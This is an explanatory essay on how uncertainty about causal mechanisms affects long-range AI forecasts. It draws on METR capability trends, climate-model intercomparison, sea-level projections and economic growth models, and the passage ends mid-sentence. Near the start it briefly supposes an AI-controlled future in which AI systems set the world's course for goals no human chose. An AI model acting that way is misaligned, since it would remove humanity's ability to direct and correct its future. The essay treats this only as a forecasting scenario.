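# Long-range AI forecasts and uncertainty about causal mechanisms

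## Parameters, causal models and long-range forecasts

Long-range AI forecasting is the attempt to predict how advanced artificial intelligence will affect the world over decades or centuries. Some of its questions are about quantities, such as how much an economy would produce once machines did most of the work. Others are about who or what will shape the far future. Forecasters who accept the same facts about today's AI systems can give very different answers, often because they have different mechanisms in mind. A mechanism is a process that would produce an outcome, such as competition between states or AI systems improving AI systems.

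Forecasters argue about three possible outcomes for control of the future. In a human-controlled future, some group of humans chooses the course, whether or not AI systems carry it out. In an AI-controlled future, AI systems set the course, in pursuit of goals that no humans chose for them. In an evolutionary future, a term from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Two forecasters can agree about every AI system now in use and still disagree about which outcome is coming, because one expects a world government and the other expects endless rivalry between states.

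A causal model is a set of assumptions, in words or equations, about which mechanisms operate and how they interact. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, splits a model into its structure, meaning the form of the relationships, and its parameters, the numbers that go into that form. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right numbers for a given causal model, while structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causal model is right. Draper complained that statisticians routinely pick one structure that fits the data well, treat it as correct, and report only parameter uncertainty. As a result, their error bands are often too narrow.

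### Two curves that start together

Suppose an economy's output starts at an index of 100. In the steady model, it grows at 2.5% a year, compounded continuously, so the index after t years is 100 × e^(0.025t). In the accelerating model, growth also starts at 2.5%, but each year's rate is 5% higher than the previous year's, so it rises to 2.625% in the second year, about 2.76% in the third and about 27% in the fiftieth. Growth could stay steady if human researchers keep finding ideas at the same pace, or accelerate if output pays for machines that speed up the search for new ideas.

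Now suppose that nobody is sure of the starting rate either, and that it could be anything from 2% to 3%.

| Starting growth | Steady, 5 years | Accelerating, 5 years | Steady, 50 years | Accelerating, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 | 112 | 272 | 6,580 |
| 2.5% | 113 | 115 | 349 | 18,750 |
| 3% | 116 | 118 | 448 | 53,400 |

Over five years, the starting rate matters more than the choice of model. Changing the rate by half a percentage point moves the index by about three points, while switching models moves it by less than two. Over fifty years, the steady model's highest figure is less than a tenth of the accelerating model's lowest, and a more precise starting rate would not close that gap. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in systems that change over time. Errors about the starting point often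 dominate at short range, but parameters and structure tend to dominate at long range because they determine where the system ends up.

A structural question can become a parameter question once somebody writes down a larger model that contains both candidates, which Draper recommends doing where possible. The accelerating model already contains the steady one, because setting its 5% to zero gives the steady model. This approach helps only with alternatives that somebody has thought of. The table, for example, doesn't include an economy that grows for thirty years and then stops growing.

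### What more data can settle

Five years of output figures, each with an error of a point or two, would not be enough to tell the steady model from the accelerating one. Draper's study gives a real example of this problem. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and engineers suspected that they failed in the cold. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models to the record of seal damage on those flights. Five of them, all of which included some effect of temperature, gave almost the same curve over the recorded temperatures. But at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of damage to a joint's main seal ranged from 54% to 97%. More launches on warm days would have made each curve more precise but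 would not have helped much in choosing between the models.

The sixth model assumed that temperature had no effect, a view that some people involved in the launch decision favoured. Draper gave all six models equal probability at the start, and the data from past flights reduced the no-effect model's probability to 0.5%.

That result contrasts with Sale and colleagues' claim that the question of the right model "cannot be answered from inside any single model, nor with additional data". The claim is too strong as a general rule, since data can clearly rule out a bad structure. It holds much better for structures that nobody has considered, and Draper gives a reason to expect many of those. With only ten yes-or-no observations, the space of all possible probability models has more than 1,000 dimensions. Each further observation roughly doubles that number, while evidence about which structure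 is right accumulates far more slowly.

AI forecasting has a version of the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a system completes on half its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which looks like exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025. The curve fitted well, with its inflection point, after which monthly gains shrink, at June 2025. The paper concluded that the data alone could not rule out either curve, and it did not claim that progress would stop.

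Later data rose above that particular curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, but warns against taking the figure literally because METR has few very long tasks to test with. Even with a large allowance for error, a curve past its inflection point should not take more than six years to reach five hours and then add seven more in ten weeks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

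The new data refuted only one set of parameters for the S-curve, and an S-curve with an inflection point a few years later still fits. Ge and colleagues also offer a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its trained reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves like these grows exponentially at first and eventually flattens. Each new breakthrough adds a curve and postpones the flattening, so long-range growth depends on whether breakthroughs will continue, and a chart of past horizons is a poor guide to that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a single path that is exponential while humans do the research, faster than exponential as AI systems shorten the time needed to build their successors, exponential again once that time reaches a floor, and finally flat. A curve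 fitted to any one of these phases would mispredict the next.

New evidence can affect one forecast more than a related one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers a METR assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate that research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

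### Robust and model-sensitive questions

A question is robust if every causal model under serious consideration gives much the same answer, and model-sensitive if the answer changes greatly with the model. For example, whether output will be higher in fifty years is robust across the steady and accelerating models, since both predict an increase. How much higher is model-sensitive, since the steady model predicts growth by a factor of about three and a half and the accelerating model predicts a factor of nearly 190.

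Robustness is a property of a specific question, including its wording and date, rather than of a whole topic. For example, both models predict that output will not have doubled after five years and will have doubled after fifty. After twenty years, however, the steady model predicts 165, which is short of doubling, and the accelerating model predicts 229, which is past it, so the answer depends on the model. A longer horizon usually makes a forecast more sensitive to the choice of model, but not always, as the agreement at fifty years shows.

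METR's data support a more robust estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long a task a given system can do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These variations test uncertainty about measurement, not about what causes progress. The post also names a bias it could not test, which is that the harder tasks may have had stronger human testers. This might change the doubling time too.

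Robustness is relative to the models considered. The answer to "will output be higher?" is no longer robust once someone adds a model in which a war shrinks the economy. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil, using ten econometric models and twelve scenarios. They concluded in their summary report that most of the uncertainty was about how rapidly prices would rise, not whether they would. Under the main scenario, the ten models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range across models of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The ten models had agreed, but they all used the same assumptions about supply and demand. Draper points out that one of the other eleven scenarios roughly resembled what happened, but anyone who planned from the main chart was giving it no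 weight.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model

Statisticians can put a number on this with the law of total variance. Variance is a measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean. Let Y be the quantity to forecast and M the causal model, with a probability attached to each candidate. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|M)] + Var(E[Y|M])

The term E[Var(Y|M)] is the average variance within each model, which comes from unknown parameters and chance. The term Var(E[Y|M]) measures how much the mean forecast varies between models. A forecaster who picks a single best model sets this second term to zero, even if that much confidence in the model isn't justified.

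In the growth example, give the two models equal odds, and within each give equal odds to starting rates of 2% and 3%. Measure output on a logarithmic scale, so that equal proportional changes count equally. After five years the choice of model accounts for about 6% of the variance. After fifty years it accounts for about 87%. (In plain index points the fifty-year share is only 44%, because the accelerating model's own range becomes so enormous. Even this calculation depends on how one words the question.)

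Draper applied the same analysis to the real cases. For Challenger, differences between models accounted for about 30% of the variance. The extra spread only strengthened the case against launching, so the conclusion that the risk was too high was robust across the models that the data had not ruled out, although the estimate of its size was not. For oil, he added the neglected scenarios and an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. Scenarios and models then each contributed about 40% of the variance. The first percentile of the wider forecast was $14, and the true price fell just below it, rather than far outside the forecast as before.

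The law of total variance also applies to yes-or-no outcomes, where it can distinguish between forecasts that give the same probability. Let Y be 1 if the future is human-controlled and 0 if it is not. One forecaster has a single model, which gives a 50% chance. Another gives equal weight to two models, one that gives 90% and one that gives 10%. Both forecast 50%, with a total variance of 0.25. The first forecaster's variance is all within the single model, but 0.16 of the second's is between models, and learning which model is right would move that forecast by 40 percentage points. This calculation assumes that people can assign probabilities to the models. When they cannot, or cannot agree on them, planners call the situation deep uncertainty and use other methods.

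### Disagreements about words

Some forecasts differ only because they are about different events. In a report for the research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models and checked by RAND staff, Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, changing the wording of the question can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

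Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. The RAND report separates three events that people conflate when they discuss AGI: when a system with some capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when its effects on the economy or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. If their answers converge when they are asked again with a fixed definition, they disagreed only about what the term meant.

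Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They trace the remaining disagreement to three cruxes (questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger question): whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI, how quickly AGI use would spread through the economy, and how fast capabilities would grow once AI systems match humans at key cognitive tasks. These disagreements are about mechanisms, so agreeing on definitions would not resolve them.

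Both sorts of confusion can arise over the question of control. Suppose that a thousand years from now AI systems make all the important decisions and enforce all the laws, to serve goals that a group of humans once gave them. Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future. A forecaster who looks at who makes the daily decisions would call it control by AI. The two could expect exactly the same events and still report opposite probabilities that humans will be in control.

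## Evidence from climate and economic projections

Climate scientists have long used many causal models to study the same question. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run their own climate models with the same assumed greenhouse gas emissions, so that anyone can compare the results. Economists do something similar when they fit many different equations to the same historical data. In both fields, models that produce very similar results for the present can produce very different projections for 2100, though only on some questions.

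### Three sources of uncertainty about the climate

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the spread of temperature projections from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios into three parts. Natural variability is the fluctuation that would occur even if greenhouse gases stayed constant, such as a run of cool years. Model uncertainty arises because models project different amounts of warming from the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty arises because nobody knows how much people will emit.

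They fitted a smooth curve to each model run and treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the wiggles around it as natural variability. For each future date, the total variance is then

T = M + I + S

where M is the variance between the models' smooth curves, I is the average variance of the wiggles, and S is the variance between the average projections for the different scenarios. This is close to the law of total variance, with scenarios as well as models as a source of spread.

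The main source of uncertainty in regional temperature projections changes with lead time. In the first decade, natural variability accounts for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most places. By the fourth decade, differences between models are the largest source almost everywhere, and account for more than 70% at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, differences between emissions scenarios are the largest source over much of the globe, although differences between models still matter more near the poles. Emissions make very little difference for about the first thirty years because the climate responds slowly, so even complete disagreement about future climate policy should barely affect temperature forecasts for the next two decades.

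Uncertainty and expected warming both increase further into the future, and Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the expected warming. This ratio is lowest about 40 years ahead for the global forecast and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. Before then, natural fluctuations are large compared with the small expected warming. Later, the differences between scenarios grow faster than the warming.

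Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, tested the older method of fitting a curve to a single run of each model to estimate its response to emissions. A slow natural swing in a run can look like part of that response, and the method then counts it as disagreement between models. They used existing runs of seven models, with 16 to 100 runs per model, each started from slightly different conditions. Averaging a model's runs removes most of the natural variability. To measure the older method's error, they applied it to many runs of one model as if each came from a different model. The true model uncertainty was zero, so any model uncertainty the method found was an error. This error peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty for global temperature, but reached up to 50% for the British Isles with some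 of the models.

With the better method, the main sources of uncertainty in global temperature follow the same sequence as before: natural variability at first, then differences between models, then emissions from about mid-century. For regional rainfall, however, the choice of emissions scenario remains unimportant all century in most places. Natural variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty in winter rain and snow near Seattle in the 2090s. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, it accounts for 40 to 80% of the uncertainty in summer rain in the first half of the century, depending on which model is used to estimate natural variability. Better models would reduce the uncertainty in some of these projections but would help little with others.

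The shares also depend on which models are included. Lehner and colleagues compared CMIP5, the fifth round of the project, with CMIP6, the sixth. The table gives the global average of the local shares for temperature, and natural variability accounts for the remainder.

| Decade | Models, CMIP5 | Scenarios, CMIP5 | Natural, CMIP5 | Models, CMIP6 | Scenarios, CMIP6 | Natural, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
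| 2015–2024 | 14% | 31% | 55% | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | 26% | 65% | 9% | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | 24% | 74% | 2% | 45% | 54% | 1% |

CMIP5 and CMIP6 agree closely on natural variability, but most of the mid-century uncertainty comes from emissions in CMIP5 and from the models in CMIP6. This is partly because CMIP6 models differ more in how strongly they respond to greenhouse gases. Another reason is that the CMIP6 scenarios begin to diverge after 2014 rather than 2005, so they have had less time to spread apart. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so their share of the uncertainty also depends on which ones the organisers chose to include. Because each modelling centre chooses its own equations and parameters, model uncertainty (M) combines structural and parameter uncertainty, and CMIP data cannot separate them.

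### What to do about the "hot" models

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged it very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C. Several CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5°C. A simple average would have weighted these "hot" models equally with the rest and raised the projected warming.

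One remedy is to weight each model by how well it reproduces the warming that has already happened. Lehner and colleagues used the weight

w = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

where x_obs is the observed warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and x_m is the model's trend over the same years. A model that warmed twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of one that matched it exactly. The weighting makes sense only if past warming is a guide to future warming, and in these models it is: the correlation between a model's trend up to 2014 and its trend up to 2100 is 0.53 in CMIP5 and 0.79 in CMIP6. Weighting brought the two rounds closer together, though how strongly to weight remains a matter of judgement. The IPCC's own approach to sea level was to use emulators, which are simple, fast substitutes for the full models, and to keep them consistent with its assessed range for climate sensitivity.

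A conditional forecast can be robust across sets of models even when the unconditional forecast is not. Projections of global rainfall for a given year are more uncertain in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. But when Lehner and colleagues looked instead at the change in rainfall for a given amount of warming, the uncertainty was almost identical in the two rounds. The projections differed much more in how fast the world would warm than in how warming would affect global rainfall.

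### Why agreement between related models is weak evidence

When 28 climate models agree, they do not provide 28 independent pieces of evidence, because modellers borrow code from one another and usually develop new models from older ones. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate Model Genealogy*, found that most CMIP5 models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some had exchanged ideas and code with other centres' models.

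A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that n models each have an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and averaging 28 models reduces the error variance by a factor of 28. If ρ is 0.3, an illustrative value, averaging them reduces it by a factor of about 3.1, and even an infinite number of such models would reduce it by a factor of only 3.3. Adding a few models built on different principles would help more than adding many related to the existing ones.

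The seven models with repeated runs in Lehner and colleagues' study happened to be quite different in structure. Their breakdown of uncertainty for global temperature and rainfall was much the same as that of all 28 CMIP5 models.

Models' errors are most correlated when every model leaves out the same thing. The University of Maryland press release *Scientists Identify Hidden Accelerant in Antarctic Ice Loss* describes a study led by Madeleine Youngs in which meltwater from floating ice changes the surrounding ocean in ways that speed up melting. Most global climate projections omit this process, so agreement among those projections, however many there are, would not be evidence of the size of its effect.

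### Sea level to 2050, 2100 and 2300

Sea level shows how an omitted or disputed mechanism can have almost no effect for decades and then dominate. *Ocean Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022), the sea-level chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, gives central projections of the rise above the 1995 to 2014 average. By 2050 the rise is 0.18 metres in the lowest-emissions scenario and 0.23 metres in the highest. By 2100 the figures are 0.38 and 0.77 metres. These projections leave out ice-sheet processes that scientists do not understand well enough to project with at least medium confidence.

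Including those processes widens the range, mostly in the later years. The detailed tables in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) compare several methods of projecting the ice sheets. Under very high emissions, the methods give the following rises in metres, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile.

| Method for the ice sheets | 2100 | 2150 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-understood processes, with no acceleration of ice loss after 2100 | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 | 1.7–4.0 |
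| Experts' judgement | 0.70–1.60 | 1.22–2.94 | 2.4–6.3 |
| One Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse | 0.82–1.19 | 2.57–4.82 | 9.5–16.2 |

The three ranges overlap in 2100, when the cliff-collapse model's central figure is 0.99 metres and the experts' is 1.00. By 2300, the model's lowest figure is three metres above the highest figure from the other two methods.

The disagreement is about West Antarctica, where much of the ice sheet rests on rock below sea level and floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. Two feedbacks could speed up the ice sheet's retreat. In marine ice sheet instability, the point where the ice begins to float moves inland into deeper water, where thicker ice flows out faster and causes further retreat. In marine ice cliff instability, the ice shelves break up and expose cliffs too tall to support their own weight. The cliffs collapse, and if the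 ice behind them is just as tall, it collapses too.

Nobody has directly observed a runaway collapse of ice cliffs. The largest projections came from a single model in which cliffs begin to fail at 80 metres above the water. In 2016 its developers, DeConto and Pollard, projected that Antarctica could add up to a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2300. They and their colleagues later lowered these figures to about 0.35 and 9 metres.

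Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, tested the idea on Thwaites Glacier with three ice-sheet models. They used a newer rule for cliff failure, based on detailed simulations of ice fracture, in which cliffs stay up until they reach 135 metres. When they removed the glacier's floating ice all at once and ran the models for 100 years, the ice front stayed close to where it began. They then forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin, where the cliffs would be taller, and removed the floating ice again. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and stopped. In both experiments the exposed ice flowed faster and thinned, so the cliffs shrank before the collapse could sustain itself.

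This is good evidence against a runaway collapse at Thwaites this century, but the agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it appears. The models use different grids and numerical methods, but the same rule for cliff failure, which is the assumption in dispute. The researchers who derived the rule think it probably underestimates how fast cliffs break. Morlighem and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that ice would have to break off 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat. Their experiments do not extend to 2300 or rule out the other feedback.

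Ice-sheet projections also depend on numerical choices. Sun and Gudmundsson re-examined the 2016 rule for cliff failure in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* and found that a model needs a grid finer than two kilometres to simulate cliff failure reliably.

The importance of this dispute depends on emissions. Under low emissions, the same three methods give overlapping ranges for sea-level rise by 2300, of 0.8 to 2.0 metres, 1.0 to 3.1 metres and 1.4 to 2.1 metres. Cliffs cannot form unless the ice shelves break up first, and ICCI's *60% of Antarctic Ice Shelves Could Disappear Under Very High Emissions* (2025) summarises a study which found that nearly all of the shelves would remain stable if warming stayed below 2°C. The projected sea level in 2300 therefore depends heavily on the choice of model under high emissions, but much less under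 low emissions. Emissions choices made this century could greatly reduce the practical importance of the scientific disagreement.

### Reporting a disagreement between models

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty that fits into a single probability distribution from ambiguity, a form of deep uncertainty that arises when reasonable analysts have several distributions and no agreed way to weight them. The IPCC handled this ambiguity with a probability box, or p-box, which shows the range between the lowest and highest values that any of the distributions gives at each percentile.

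For 2100 under very high emissions, the box's central range runs from 0.63 metres, the lowest 17th percentile in the table, to 1.60 metres, the highest 83rd percentile. Every distribution in the box puts at least a 66% chance on that range. By 2150 the range is 0.98 to 4.82 metres. The box's width at a single percentile measures how much the methods disagree, separately from the uncertainty within each one. Unlike an average, the box doesn't require anyone to decide how probable cliff collapse is. However, one extreme model can set the box's edge, and the box doesn't show how credible that model is.

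Earlier IPCC reports handled the problem less openly. The first three, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their projection tables and described a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise this century as unlikely. The 2007 report said its authors could not assess how likely such a contribution was. The 2013 report gave a likely range, with a caveat that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Planners who use a forecast will often take its numbers without the warning about the model. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without an IPCC author's help. Four of them read the likely range as having a 90% probability, although the IPCC meant about 66%. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

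Some statements about sea level hold whichever ice-sheet model is right. Fox-Kemper and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the sea will keep rising until at least 2100. The IPCC also has high confidence that the rise will eventually exceed 1.01 metres in any scenario with further warming, although the timing depends on the model and it could take centuries or millennia.

### Fitting many equations to the same economic data

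Climate economists have records of temperature and output for many countries, but no accepted theory of how temperature affects output. Their projections depend heavily on whether they assume that heat reduces the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose a hotter climate makes output 1% lower than it would have been. If the effect is on the level, output is still 1% lower after 80 years. If the effect is on growth, output loses a further 1% every year, and after 80 years it is 0.99^80, or about 45%, of what it would have been.

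Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, fitted 800 plausible equations to the same data. They tested each one by estimating it on part of the data and predicting the rest. Many were statistically indistinguishable in this test, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best-performing equations in which temperature affects growth, the 95% range for the effect of warming on world output by 2100 ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. The equations in which temperature affects only the level of output projected losses centred on 1 to 3%.

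The result resembles the steady and accelerating growth curves in the previous section, but with real data and hundreds of models. Still, the data provided some evidence about structure. When Newell and colleagues allowed the temperatures of earlier years to affect output, the results pointed towards effects on levels rather than on growth. That is a reason to give the enormous gains and losses less weight, but not to ignore them, since a slow effect on growth would be hard to detect in a few decades of noisy data.

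A later study illustrates the risk of relying on one specification. *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used data from more than 1,600 regions and estimated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% by about 2050, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that the results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. Excluding that country reduced the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz argued that the original paper had also treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were, which made its uncertainty range too narrow.

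*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. When the researchers corrected the data, changed some of their statistical controls and allowed for the links between regions, their mid-century estimate fell only slightly, to 17%, and the range widened to between 6 and 31%. The retraction is therefore poor evidence that climate damage will be small. It does show that a long-range result can depend on a few observations even when the dataset is very large, and that this problem may be much worse for 2100 than for 2050. Treating related regions as independent evidence is the same mistake as treating related climate models that way.

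Model structure also has a large effect on policy figures. The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Moore and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The structural choices that mattered most included whether damage persists in later years, how the model represents the Earth system, and whether a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. The last of these is a value judgement, so evidence about the climate cannot settle it.

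Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who had produced the estimates. The respondents thought the literature had explored too few of the structural variations and that its estimates were too low as a result. After the team adjusted the mix of models to match the experts' views about structure and discounting, the average estimate rose from $132 a tonne to $283. The adjusted figure depends on those experts being right, but the survey is direct evidence that published models are a poor sample of the models specialists consider plausible. Researchers often start from an existing model and change one part of it, which leaves many combinations untried.

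### A century of growth without advanced AI

Economists are also very unsure about long-run growth. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical model of slow changes in past growth. Their median forecast for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, considerably more uncertainty than existing forecasts had allowed for. At 2.1%, output per person grows by a factor of about 6.5 over those 90 years. The factor is about 2.4 if growth is one standard deviation lower and about 17 if it is one standard deviation higher.

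*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) presents a joint model of growth in 113 countries, based on data from 1900 to 2017. Growth in different countries moves together, so the records of all of them can inform the forecast for each. This made the forecast ranges narrower than forecasting each country separately, but the ranges for the next hundred years were still very wide.

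Both studies assume that the same sort of process will drive growth over the next century as over the last one. Conditions varied widely in the last century, which included two world wars, the Great Depression and the rapid growth of East Asia, but there was no economy in which machines could do nearly all of the work. A forecaster who expects such an economy could accept every figure in the two studies as an estimate of growth without that change and still expect growth far outside their ranges. The studies are most useful to AI forecasters as a baseline, since they show how wide a reasonable range for 2100 is even without a new mechanism.

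### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate models share a foundation in physics that models of advanced AI lack. Climate modellers disagree about clouds and ice cliffs, but they agree on the conservation of energy and how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which limits how far their projections can diverge. There are no comparable laws for how quickly AI systems could improve their successors, or for how states would behave once they had such systems.

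The second advantage is that climate projections can be tested against past observations. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and Camargo, 2022) compared the IPCC's 2013 projections with sea-level measurements from 2007 onwards and found that the two were highly consistent. The weights for the hot models also depend on more than thirty years of observed warming. Forecasters can test a model of AI progress on recent AI systems, but they have no earlier case of AI doing most of an economy's work or governing a state.

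Ice cliffs are a closer comparison for long-range AI forecasts because nobody has observed the most important process, and early projections represented it with a single model. Even with shared physics, sea-level projections for 2300 differed by ten metres. Models that forecast AI over centuries should probably diverge more than that in relative terms, and if they agree closely, shared assumptions are a likely explanation.

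Climate researchers can fix a path for emissions and calculate the warming that follows, which keeps human choices separate from the physical model. That separation is much harder when forecasting who will control the far future, because decisions by governments and AI companies are part of the mechanism. A government that sees AI systems gaining power may restrict them, and its rivals may respond by speeding up. A model that fixed all of those decisions in advance would leave out much of the competition it was supposed to study.

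## Economic models of advanced AI

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. At the high end, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers whether world output could grow explosively, usually defined as more than 30% a year, by 2100.

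Davidson and Acemoglu differ in what they assume about labour. Davidson considers AI that can replace human workers in nearly all tasks, so that an economy could build more workers as it now builds more machines. Acemoglu considers AI that lowers costs on a limited set of tasks over the next decade. Their forecasts cover different periods, so both could be right. But economists who look at the same later decades also disagree, mostly about whether a few tasks that only humans can do would hold back the rest of the economy.

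### From cost savings to productivity

Total factor productivity is how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on it with a version of Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.65%. Acemoglu's upper limit is 0.66% over ten years. He suspects even this is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and many later tasks will depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

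Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel disputed some of these empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. That is ten times Acemoglu's figure, and the difference mostly reflects uncertainty about parameter values.

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes because it weights each task by its present share of costs. If AI made some tasks almost free, those shares would change, and the total gain would depend on how well the cheap tasks could substitute for the expensive ones.

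### A worked example of substitution

Suppose that an economy's output is

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is machine input, L is human input, which stays at 1, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is 2 (ρ = 0.5), a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machine input per unit of human input. If it is 0.5 (ρ = −1), they use only 0.5% more.

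| Machine input | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | Labour's share, elasticity 0.5 | Labour's share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 52% | 49% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 | 91% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 | 99.9% | 3% |

When machine input rises by 10%, Hulten's theorem predicts that output will rise by 5%, because machines account for half of costs. This is nearly right whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2. Output rises from 1 to 1.048 in the first case and 1.049 in the second, a difference too small to detect in real output data. With a thousand times the machine input, however, output is about 2 if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 266 if it is 2. Output stays below 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, however many machines are added, but has no upper limit at an elasticity of 2.

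Labour's share of income is a better early test than output, because it moves in opposite directions in the two cases. Jones and Tonetti look at a similar measure, the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, in which an input becomes more plentiful but earns a smaller share. Most direct estimates for capital and labour are also below 1, and those Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.3 to 0.7.

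This is fairly strong evidence about past machines, which needed people to work alongside them, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that could do those people's work too.

### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of production partly inspired by the O-ring failure that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a process with many essential steps, the worst step, called a weak link, limits the whole. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while humans still have to decide which matrix to invert. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

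Jones and Tonetti's model separates two kinds of substitution that the example above combined. Within any one task, a machine that can do the work is a perfect substitute for a person. Between tasks, substitution is poor, with an elasticity σ of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

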